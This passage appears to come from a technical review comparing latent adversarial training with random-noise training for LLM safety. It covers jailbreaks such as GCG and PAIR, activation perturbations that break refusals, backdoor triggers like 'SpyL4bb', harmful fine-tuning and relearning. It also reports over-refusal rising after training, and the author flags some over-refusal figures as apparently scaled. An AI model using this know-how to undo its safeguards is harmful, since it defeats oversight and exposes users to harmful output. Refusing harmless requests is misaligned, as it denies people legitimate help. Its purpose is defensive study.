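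The trojan result is even less certain. The trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the poisoned data. One, about an AI accident with no survivors, was labelled "non-injurious", and another, about a robot doctor healing a patient, was labelled "injurious". Four are truly injurious and four are not, which makes only 16 pairs to rank. If one pair swaps order, the ROC-AUC for the trojans moves by 6.25 points. A few such swaps could produce a 1.0% difference in area.

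The choice of an early layer also fits poorly with Casper and colleagues' argument for perturbing deeper in the network. In the chat model, they also perturbed an early layer, the fourth of 32. These layers are close to the embeddings, which may be why LAT and embedding adversarial training gave such similar results. The search also takes more computation there than in ResNet-50, because every PGD step has to rerun about 88% of the layers.

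### Text generation

The text-generation experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and most resemble chatbot safety training. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, so that it learned some behaviour a developer would want to remove. They ran the experiment once with Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and once with BeaverTails, which labels replies as harmless or harmful. They planted each trojan, a keyword followed by a nonsensical sentence, in 25 of the desirable examples.

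In the second stage they trained on 10,000 desirable examples. For LAT they perturbed the residual stream, which worked better than perturbing the attention queries, keys or values. They measured forgetting by comparing the rise in loss on undesirable text and on the trojan sentences with the rise on desirable text.

With the Helpful-Harmless data, all the results for undesirable text lay roughly on one line, with noise, embedding adversarial training and LAT offering the same trade-off. Noise therefore matched gradient search here, but the match is not informative. Casper and colleagues think the preferred and rejected replies were so similar that a model could hardly forget one kind without forgetting the other. If so, no method could have outperformed the others.

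On BeaverTails, which separates harmful from harmless text more clearly, LAT beat embedding adversarial training across the frontier. Casper and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about noise on this test, but they find overall that LAT at its best layer usually dominates both other methods. In the abstract of the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they compare LAT only with adversarial training and do not mention noise.

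In trojan removal, LAT dominated embedding adversarial training with the Helpful-Harmless data, but the ranking reversed with BeaverTails, even though the trojans were the same. The BeaverTails test was the only one in which LAT broadly lost. Because the ranking depended on the fine-tuning data, these results are a poor basis for any general claim about which perturbation removes hidden behaviour.

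In some runs, training entrenched a trojan, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentence. This happened with noise, embedding adversarial training and LAT, for certain settings and stopping times. Since noise sometimes had this effect without any gradient search, the search may not be the cause. The cause could be the clean fine-tuning that all three methods share, or perturbation of any kind. A comparison run with fine-tuning but no perturbation would have helped to separate these two explanations.

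All of these measurements concern the probability of fixed texts. A model can assign a lower probability to one harmful reply and still write a different one when somebody asks. Casper and colleagues trained on desirable replies without focusing on refusals, and they left jailbreaks to future work. Their noise control is therefore good evidence that gradient search helps more than random noise against unfamiliar attacks on images, but weak evidence about whether it does so in refusal training.

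### How easily noise disturbs a refusal

Noise training can only teach a model to keep refusing under noise if noise in its activations sometimes stops it from refusing. Otherwise, the noise barely changes the loss on refusals and the training has nothing to correct. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, measured how often noise stops models from refusing. They gave 12 open-weight models 100 harmful requests and added random noise to the activations at one layer at a time while the model wrote its answer.

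They rescaled every noise vector to suit the activation that it disturbed. Let $h$ be the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers with mean $\mu(h)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(h)$, and let $\delta$ be a Gaussian draw. The perturbation is

$$\delta'=\mu(h)+\sigma(h)\,\frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)},$$

which has exactly the same mean and standard deviation as $h$. The squared length of any vector is $d$ times the sum of its squared mean and its squared standard deviation, so

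$$\|\delta'\|^2=d\,\big(\mu(h)^2+\sigma(h)^2\big)=\|h\|^2.$$

The noise is therefore as long as the activation. When the mean is close to zero, the noise is also nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The perturbations are large in length, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. Only their first-order effect is modest, because by the square-root-of-dimension rule, a worst-case perturbation about 1.6% as long as the activation would have the same effect in 4,096 dimensions.

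Rescaling the noise made a large difference in some models. Gu and colleagues compared the perplexity of the answers, which is high when text is improbable and often signals gibberish. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 886 without noise, 702 with rescaled noise and more than 620,000 with noise that they had not rescaled. Rescaling made little difference for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where the figures were 4.0, 7.8 and 6.5 in the same order. A noise level that barely affects one model can ruin the output of another, which is a problem for any comparison that uses the same absolute noise level across models.

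On four of the models, Gu and colleagues also replaced the random vector with a direction computed from the model's gradients for a harmful answer, rescaled in the same way. They report two success rates. The any-layer rate counts a request as a success if the perturbation worked at one or more layers. The single-layer rate counts only the successes at the layer that had the most.

| Model | Any layer, noise | Any layer, gradient | Single layer, noise | Single layer, gradient |
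|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 100% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 100% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 99% | 41% | 82% |

Noise looks nearly as harmful as the gradient direction when measured by the any-layer rate, with a gap of three points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the single-layer rate, the gradient direction is twice as effective as noise on that model and much more effective on both Qwen models. Noise is about as effective as the gradient direction only on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no safety training.

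The any-layer rate is high partly because the perturbation gets 28 or 32 chances at each request, one per layer. Gu and colleagues collected the cases from eight models in which noise had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and 4,862 cases passed their checks. The models' layer counts imply that they ran 29,600 trials, so about 16% succeeded. If the layers were independent, a 16% chance at each of 32 layers would produce an any-layer rate above 99%. Choosing the layer afterwards, separately for each request, is also a form of search, over layers instead of directions.

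Errors by the judge can also inflate the any-layer success rate, because a single false alarm among 32 answers counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, the any-layer rate would be 81% even if the noise never worked. Gu and colleagues used the language model QwQ-32B as the judge. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 answers, compared with 62% for GPT-4.

The single-layer rate avoids most of this inflation but depends on the random seed. Gu and colleagues repeated the noise test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds and got single-layer rates of 42%, 56% and 65%. The 41% in the main results comes from the least effective seed. With the most effective seed, the gradient direction's lead would shrink from 41 points to 17. The standard error of about five points on each rate is too small to explain a 17-point lead, but "twice as effective" overstates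 what the experiment supports.

Gu and colleagues also tried a gradient direction that makes the model's refusal less likely, without regard to what replaces it. Untargeted LAT would use this direction in refusal training. Its any-layer rates ranged from 73% to 92%, lower than random noise's on all four models. At the single most vulnerable layer, it beat noise only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 49% to 41%, and trailed by 8 to 22 points on the other three.

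The gradient probably failed to beat a random direction here for two reasons. First, a gradient describes the loss only near the current activation, and a single step whose length equals the activation's norm goes far beyond that region. PGD, which takes many small steps, might have done much better. Second, the objective pushes the model away from a refusal, which may produce nonsense instead of compliance, and the judge counted nonsense as safe.

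The loss follows the theory's predictions better when the activation is closer to its original value. Gu and colleagues used 20 samples on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and moved the activation in small steps along the harmful-answer gradient and along a random direction. The loss curved much more sharply along the gradient. In the larger tests, noise consistently raised the loss on the model's original answer, and the gradient direction raised it more than noise did on all four models.

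Gu and colleagues added fresh noise before each new token and found that the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed output distributions increased steadily with the token's position. Success rates also rose with the length of the answer, although less smoothly in base models. A test that covers only the first few words of a reply would underestimate the effect of a constant level of noise.

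*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) gives separate evidence that refusals are sensitive to undirected noise. Gaussian noise, which requires no gradient to compute, raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% when added to the activations of open-weight models.

Large random noise breaks refusals often enough to give noise training failures to correct. This may not hold at the perturbation sizes used in LAT, because for small perturbations the average effect of noise is proportional to the square of its length.

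### Patch training with random noise

Gu and colleagues used their measurements to design a defence they call Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, which is a form of noise training despite its name. For each harmful request, they pick a layer where noise had previously produced an unsafe answer, add a new rescaled random vector there, and train the model to give its original safe answer. They choose requests and layers that have proved vulnerable, but they do not search for the vector's direction.

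The training is very short, at 20 steps with a batch size of one on each of four graphics processors and two batches per step. That comes to about 160 examples. Afterwards Gu and colleagues average the trained weights with the original ones:

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}.$$

The trained model's share of the finished model, $\lambda$, is the largest value up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within five points of the original model's. The original therefore makes up at least half of the finished model, and nine-tenths of it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

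They tested the models on collected cases that they had held back from training. The table gives the success rate of noise at the most vulnerable layer before and after, along with accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | $\lambda$ | Noise success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
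| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The success rate of noise fell on all six models. These figures compare the most vulnerable layer before training with the most vulnerable layer after, which is often a different one, so the test is stricter than tracking one fixed layer. The size of the fall roughly follows $\lambda$. It was 14% of the original rate at 0.1, between 39% and 50% at 0.2 and 0.3, and between 53% and 64% at 0.5. This pattern is good evidence that the training caused the improvement. It also suggests that a larger share of the trained weights would have lowered the success rate further, but with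 some loss of general ability.

The improvement Gu and colleagues report may come from refusal training rather than the noise. Every training example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, so their method includes a small amount of refusal training. They do not report a model trained on the same examples without noise, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, refusal examples alone had a large effect on several attacks.

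Gu and colleagues did not include a gradient-trained arm either, although they already had a gradient method that would have fitted into the same training loop. They also do not report how the patched models perform against the gradient direction. The test in the table uses the same kind of noise as the training, so noise training should do best on it. Robey and colleagues' noise-trained image classifier also withstood random noise but failed under PGD.

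The held-out cases may also be less new than they seem. All 4,862 came from the same 100 requests, about 49 per request across the eight models. Gu and colleagues put 60% of the cases in the training set and 40% in the test set, and they do not mention keeping all cases from a request in the same set. If they split the cases at random, most test requests would also have appeared in training, with noise at a different layer.

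A further test used requests that had played no part in building the collection. It took the remaining 420 from AdvBench, the set that supplied the original 100, and others from a second benchmark, HEx-PHI. The attack success rates were:

| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9% → 42.1% | 20.2% → 20.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 24.5% → 16.9% | 43.7% → 9.1% |
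| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% → 33.3% | 62.0% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% |

Every rate fell, by anywhere from 0.1 to 47 points. The largest drops were on HEx-PHI, where three models went from answering between 44% and 63% of the requests to answering 16% or fewer. These are the most encouraging results for the method, because the requests were new.

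Gu and colleagues do not state whether they added noise to the models' activations when testing these requests. A rate of 45.5% would be surprising for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without noise, since they report elsewhere that safety-trained models almost never complied before an attack. If they did add noise, the test again measures resistance to the disturbance used in training. Otherwise, it measures ordinary refusal of plainly worded requests, which training on 160 safe answers without noise might also improve. In either case, the test does not measure resistance to jailbreaks such as GCG or PAIR.

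The tests of general ability, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, would detect a loss of arithmetic or everyday knowledge, but neither contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. They would therefore miss a rise in over-refusal, which would lower the attack success rates in both tables.

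## Adversaries that aim at a harmful answer

Casper and colleagues' search was untargeted, which may be a weak way to attack a refusal. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an untargeted gradient direction usually did no better than random noise, but a direction computed for a specific harmful answer usually did better than noise. Several defences against jailbreaks train on perturbations that push the model toward a harmful answer or remove the signal that leads to a refusal. The main experiments on these defences include refusal training without perturbation, but none includes a random noise control.

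### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues developed targeted LAT. Each of their training examples consists of a harmful request, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. Let $h$ be the model's residual-stream activations on the request, and $P(\cdot\mid h+\delta)$ the probability of an answer once a perturbation $\delta$ has changed them. PGD looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that minimizes

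$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\ln P(r\mid h+\delta)-\ln\big(1-P(c\mid h+\delta)\big).$$

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. The weight update then keeps $\delta$ fixed and swaps the two answers:

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\ln P(c\mid h+\delta)-\ln\big(1-P(r\mid h+\delta)\big).$$

These are the "toward" and "away" terms of refusal training, computed under the perturbation. Another term, computed without it, preserves the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this term penalizes divergence from the original model's output distribution.

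The search perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. Sheshadri and colleagues tried other choices and chose four evenly spaced layers, which typically worked better than one. They do not perturb the answer's token positions because the search and the weight update use different answers.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an untargeted search, which only tried to stop the model from refusing. This harmed general performance less than the targeted search did, but the model was much less robust to GCG and prefilling, and comparable or slightly less robust to most other attacks. An untargeted search can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, whereas a prefilling attack starts the model on a compliant answer, which is much closer to what the targeted search simulates. Random noise has no target either. That doesn't mean it would match untargeted search, but a tie between noise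 and untargeted LAT, like the one Casper and colleagues found in one of their text experiments, is little evidence of how noise would compare with targeted LAT.

### How much comes from refusal training

The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are enough for part of the subtraction that a full comparison requires. The "adversaries" arm adds perturbations found by search to the embeddings and the four hidden layers. AutoPrompt is an older method that uses gradients to guide its search over tokens.

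| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversaries | Refusal training's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 84% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 93% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% | none |

For GCG, refusal training alone produces 15.8 points of the 18.8-point total drop, or about 84% of the improvement, without any perturbation.

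Percentage points can understate what the adversaries add, because refusal training leaves few successful attacks to remove. Refusal training cuts the GCG success rate to about a fifth, and the adversaries cut what remains to less than a quarter. A developer who expects millions of attempts may care more about the ratio than the three-point difference.

The pattern was different for PAIR. Refusal training raised its success rate by 5.4 points, and adding the adversaries lowered it by 11.0, so the net improvement came entirely from the adversaries. The model may have learned to refuse requests worded like its training data and become less likely to refuse PAIR's rewordings. Perturbing the activations would make that shortcut less reliable, and random noise might too.

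PAIR is therefore a more practical test for a noise control than GCG. If noise closed half of the gap between refusal training and the adversaries, it would score 8.8% against PAIR, compared with 3.3% for the adversaries. Separating those scores by two standard errors would take about 150 independent requests per arm. Against GCG, the scores would be 2.4% and 0.9%, and the same separation would take about 570 requests per arm.

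The figures also depend on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, and estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful were false positives. With the HarmBench benchmark's grader, GCG's success rate on the original model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, and PAIR's was 54.0% instead of 8.9%. They report that the comparisons between methods stayed similar, but the 84% could easily change with a different grader.

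Training with the adversaries slightly reduced general ability. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 63.8% for the original model, 63.9% after refusal training and 61.3% with the adversaries. All three models complied with at least 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Refusal examples had much less effect in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment on backdoors, also called trojans. They used five language models that the organizers of a public competition had trained to answer harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appeared. The defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not the phrase.

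The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, measured relative to a frozen copy of itself. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with and without targeted LAT, perturbing layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 so that the model preferred the harmful answer. They then inserted the real trigger and scored the responses with a reward model that gives higher scores to safer text. Four of the five backdoors gave these average scores:

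| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth backdoor, DPO alone made the hidden behaviour slightly stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO brought little or no improvement overall, which somewhat understates its effect, since it produced 58% of the total gain on SpyL4bb and 46% on GlobalWarmingIsReal!, though only 5% on ILoveAppleJuice. Still, every score with DPO alone stayed below zero, and LAT raised all of them to zero or above. Without a trigger, most scores were between 3 and 4.4 for both methods, so LAT did not achieve this by ruining ordinary answers.

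They also gave the defender approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. DPO still failed in most cases. With LAT, the scores rose to between 0.7 and 3.8.

Ordinary training has little to correct here because the model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent. A targeted perturbation can produce the harmful preference without the trigger, and training can then remove it. Small random noise would have to disturb the same mechanism by chance, so searching for the perturbation may well matter more here than for plain jailbreaks. This is a prediction, since the experiment did not include training with random noise.

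### Searching in the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues aim at a harmful answer too, but they perturb only the token embeddings. They developed two methods. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) combines toward and away terms with ordinary conversations. Continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO) needs no ordinary conversations, because it measures every change relative to the original model. With $P_0$ for the original model's probabilities, it computes

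$$m=\ln\frac{P(c\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(r\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(r\mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $\beta$ sets how far the model should move. The perturbation affects only the model in training.

They tested whether the gains came from the perturbations or from fine-tuning itself, by training with and without the attack. These are GCG's success rates on Gemma-2B, over 40 requests:

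| CAPO training | GCG success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| No perturbation | 67.5% |
| One search step | 7.5% |
| Ten search steps | 17.5% |

Fine-tuning without perturbation stopped one attack out of 40. That is about 5% of the improvement from ten-step training, compared with 84% in Sheshadri and colleagues' GCG result. On another model, Phi-3-mini, training without perturbation raised GCG's success rate from 25% to 27.5%, while CAPO reduced it to zero.

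The loss may explain part of this disagreement. With $\beta=0.25$, CAPO stops increasing the margin $m$ once it reaches 2, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' loss has no such stopping point. At $m=2$, the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are about 7.4 times what they were originally. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so without perturbation the model can reach this margin with a slight change. Under attack, the harmful answer becomes far more likely, and the weights have to change much more to restore the same margin. The arm without perturbation may therefore have received very little refusal training.

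Thorough optimization does not seem essential, because one full-length step along the gradient unexpectedly did at least as well as ten smaller ones, though the gap is only four requests. But even one step uses the gradient to choose a direction, and the experiment had no arm with a random perturbation of the same length. Gemma-2B's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so random noise of that length on one token would have only about 1/45 of the gradient step's first-order effect. An arm with such noise would probably score close to the arm without perturbation unless the noise were much larger.

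Robustness to GCG did not always carry over to PAIR, which rewords the request. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, PAIR's success rate was 40% after CAT and zero after CAPO, which uses a different loss. Perturbing the embeddings was evidently not enough to protect against rewording, and the choice of loss also mattered.

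Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies they calculated the correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with different settings. This supports using embedding attacks as a stand-in for GCG on Gemma, but not for jailbreaks in general.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-chat with perturbations to the embeddings alone. GCG's success rate fell from 16.8% to 1.9%, PAIR's from 17.7% to 3.0%, and prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%. Perturbing the hidden layers as well could lower these rates by only a few percentage points more. The Llama-3 experiment used both kinds of perturbation together, so its 0.9% success rate for GCG can't be attributed to either one alone.

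### Removing the refusal direction

A perturbation can also be well aimed without any gradient search. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, build on earlier evidence that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. They calculate this direction at each layer as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Scaled to unit length, it is $\hat r$, and they remove it from an activation by

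$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h.$$

ReFAT trains the model to refuse even with this direction removed. It perturbs half of the harmful examples and recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Each update takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, which is close to the compute used by noise training.

Yu and colleagues present the refusal direction as an approximation to the worst-case perturbation. To test this, they added it to the residual stream and compared its effect with the effects of 99 random vectors of the same length. In the last few layers, the refusal direction's effect ranked near the top.

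This is a random-direction control, but it is easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors has only about 2.5/64, or 4%, of its length along the worst direction. To first order, any vector with more than 4% of the worst-case effect would usually rank first. A high rank therefore shows that the refusal direction is much better than chance, but not that it is close to the worst case.

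The printed formulas also have their signs reversed. The "safety score" is the log-probability of refusing divided by the log-probability of complying. Both are negative, so the score falls as refusal becomes more likely. The test also adds the refusal direction instead of subtracting it. Read literally, the result means this direction strengthens refusals more than random ones do. Reversing a direction reverses its first-order effect, so the intended conclusion may still hold.

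In the training experiment, the refusal-training arm used the same data with nothing removed. The attack success rates were:

| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT | Refusal training's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | none |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 55% |
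| Mistral-7B, human-written jailbreaks | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 87% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% | 13% |
| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% | 30% |
| Gemma-7B, human-written jailbreaks | 26.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 100% |

Refusal training accounts for anywhere from none to all of the reduction in attack success, depending on the attack and model. Its share was small for GCG on all three models. For the fixed set of human-written prompts, its share was large on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. On Llama-3-8B, however, refusal training left the success rate for those prompts at about 7%, and ReFAT lowered it to 5.5%. The GCG results differ from those of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose refusal training stopped most GCG attacks.

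In their refusal training, Yu and colleagues only made the refusal more likely, while Sheshadri and colleagues also made a harmful answer less likely. That extra "away" term may explain much of the protection against GCG, which is designed to make the model begin a compliant answer.

The tests differ as well. Yu and colleagues attacked the LAT-trained Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. GCG succeeded 9.1% of the time and PAIR 20.7%, compared with 0.9% and 3.3% in the original experiment. Yu and colleagues used different requests and averaged the verdicts of three judges. With differences this large, the 84% share is best treated as a result for one recipe under one test.

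ReFAT did about as well as the methods that use gradients. On Llama-3-8B, it did better than LAT against PAIR (11.5% vs. 20.7%) but worse against GCG (13.3% vs. 9.1%). The comparison favours ReFAT a little, because Yu and colleagues tuned its settings but mostly kept the defaults for the other methods. The results still suggest that a useful perturbation does not have to come from PGD.

The training experiment had no arm that removed a random direction instead of $\hat r$. Replacing $\hat r$ with a random unit vector would be a poor control because it would typically remove only about 1/64 of the activation's length. A fair noise arm would need to change the activation by the same amount as ReFAT does, but in a direction unrelated to refusal.

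### Many directions instead of one

All of these methods train on one perturbation at a time for each request, and the targeted ones always push towards the same harmful answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this exposes the model to too few kinds of failure. A real jailbreak may produce role-play, computer code or an answer in another language.

Distribution-aware adversarial training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2026, addresses the problem by varying the requests. According to Chen and colleagues, it uses a diffusion-based language model to generate diverse harmful requests, then perturbs each one towards a fixed harmful answer. Chen and colleagues' method, Target-free LAT, varies the perturbations instead and does not direct them towards a harmful answer.

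Target-free LAT starts with 64 random orthonormal directions $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$. It adds each direction, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to every token's activation at layer 10. It then measures the resulting shift in the activations at layer 20, averages this shift over eight harmful requests, and uses the average shifts as the columns of a matrix $C$. Finally, it takes ten gradient steps on the directions to increase the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values.

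The nuclear norm rewards large shifts that point in different directions. Two identical shifts of length 1 have singular values of $\sqrt2$ and 0, giving a norm of 1.41, while two at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, giving a norm of 2. Averaging over requests cancels any shift that points a different way for each request, so the search favours directions with a consistent effect. After the search, the model trains for 20 steps to refuse under all 64 directions.

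Chen and colleagues followed one such search step by step. They measured the effective rank of $C$, which is 64 when the shifts spread evenly over 64 dimensions and 1 when they all lie along one line. They counted an output as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.3.

| Search step | Effective rank | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 55.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% |
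| 2 | 39.5 | 72% |
| 5 | 40.0 | 70% |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% |

The random directions were the most varied by this measure, but they produced harmful outputs only about a quarter as often as the optimized ones. Their 17% rate is still not negligible, although Chen and colleagues write that random directions rarely cause jailbreaks. It is close to the roughly 16% of trials in which Gu and colleagues' noise broke a refusal. Unless the model answered many of these requests without any perturbation, training on random noise would have given it some failures to learn from.

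Chen and colleagues' main ablation, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared training without perturbation, with targeted LAT using one direction, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, and with all 512. Targeted LAT resisted jailbreaks better than unperturbed training, and the 64 directions did better still, matching the full 512. They conclude that the robustness comes from the range of behaviours covered, not the number of directions.

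The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that increasing the number of varied directions from 64 to 512 adds little. To show that variety is the cause, it would need an arm with 64 similar directions. The one-direction arm differs from the others in its objective as well as its variety, because its search aims at a fixed answer. One of the two robustness measures tests the models on the 512 directions that the largest arm trained on. The other, the StrongREJECT score, avoids this problem.

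Chen and colleagues' sensitivity tests suggest that the strength of the perturbations matters as well as their variety. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 made the perturbations more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became much more robust. Above 15, the outputs became even more varied but less harmful, and robustness declined slightly. Larger values of $\lambda$ may also have pushed the activations too far from anything the model normally encounters, so these tests don't isolate the effect of either strength or variety.

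Training on the random starting directions would come much closer. These directions are varied but weak, and using them only requires skipping the ten search steps. The method draws new random directions every round but always optimizes them before training, and the appendices on its theory, settings and costs include no arm that trains on them unoptimized. If that arm matched the optimized one, coverage would explain the gain and the search would be unnecessary. If it scored close to unperturbed training, directions would need to be strong as well as varied.

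Skipping the search would save less time here than in targeted LAT. Chen and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds to construct each direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT, because they process all 64 directions at once. They count only 0.31 passes per direction, but each pass carries 64 perturbed copies, so the count doesn't reflect much of the computation or the additional memory.

Across seven attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score (where lower is safer) was 15.7 for the original model, 6.6 for targeted LAT, 7.2 for ReFAT, 6.3 for DAT and 4.2 for Target-free LAT. About two-thirds of Target-free LAT's advantage over targeted LAT came from CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Targeted LAT lowered the score on that attack only from 22.3 to 19.2, while Target-free LAT lowered it to 8.3. This fits the argument about coverage,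 since some of the optimized directions made the model answer in code.

### Over-refusal after training

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are the shares that each model refused:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.58% | 9.97% | 1.21% |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51% | 38.44% | 4.67% |
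| ReFAT | 16.72% | 29.87% | 3.63% |
| Deep-Refusal | 18.09% | 32.33% | 3.92% |
| DAT | 15.35% | 27.43% | 3.33% |
| Target-free LAT | 12.48% | 19.52% | 4.15% |

Deep-Refusal, a method related to ReFAT, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT raised over-refusal from 9.97% to 38.44%, which could account for some of its resistance to jailbreaks. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance with harmless requests, but those requests were probably easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

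Each of the four rival methods multiplies the original model's rate by nearly the same factor on all three models: 3.86 for Targeted LAT, 3.00 for ReFAT, 3.24 for Deep-Refusal and 2.75 for DAT. Multiplying the other two models' original rates by the exact ratios from the Llama column reproduces the remaining eight figures to two decimal places. Separate measurements on three models would almost never agree so closely, so some of these figures look as if someone scaled them from another model's results instead of measuring them. Target-free LAT's figures do not follow this pattern.

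Until Chen and colleagues explain the regularity, the 38.44% and Target-free LAT's apparent advantage on Qwen and Llama are weak evidence about targeted LAT. The table also has no row for plain refusal training, so even if every figure were correct, it would not show how much of the over-refusal comes from the perturbations and how much from the refusal examples.

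## Noise as protection against harmful fine-tuning and relearning

Most of the attacks discussed so far work through the prompt. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can instead retrain it until it stops refusing. Some companies sell this access. Customers upload training examples, and the company fine-tunes its model on them and hosts the result. A few harmful examples among ordinary ones can undo much of the refusal training while the model still does well at the customer's task.

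Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge about biological weapons, instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small sample of the removed material, and the model recovers much of the rest.

Harmful fine-tuning and relearning both change a model's weights in a particular direction, because fine-tuning follows a gradient. Random noise should therefore protect against them less well than perturbations found by search, and most of the experiments support this.

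### Vaccine and its noise control

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that the outputs of a model's attention layers on the original refusal examples drifted further as the share of harmful data in fine-tuning rose. If a layer computes $Wx$ and fine-tuning changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, its output changes by $\Delta W x$. The next layer therefore receives the weight change as a perturbation to its input activations, and a company can train the model to withstand such perturbations before it sees any customer's data.

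Each Vaccine update has three steps:

1. The model runs on a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals, and a backward pass gives the gradient $g_l$ of the loss at the output of every attention layer $l$.
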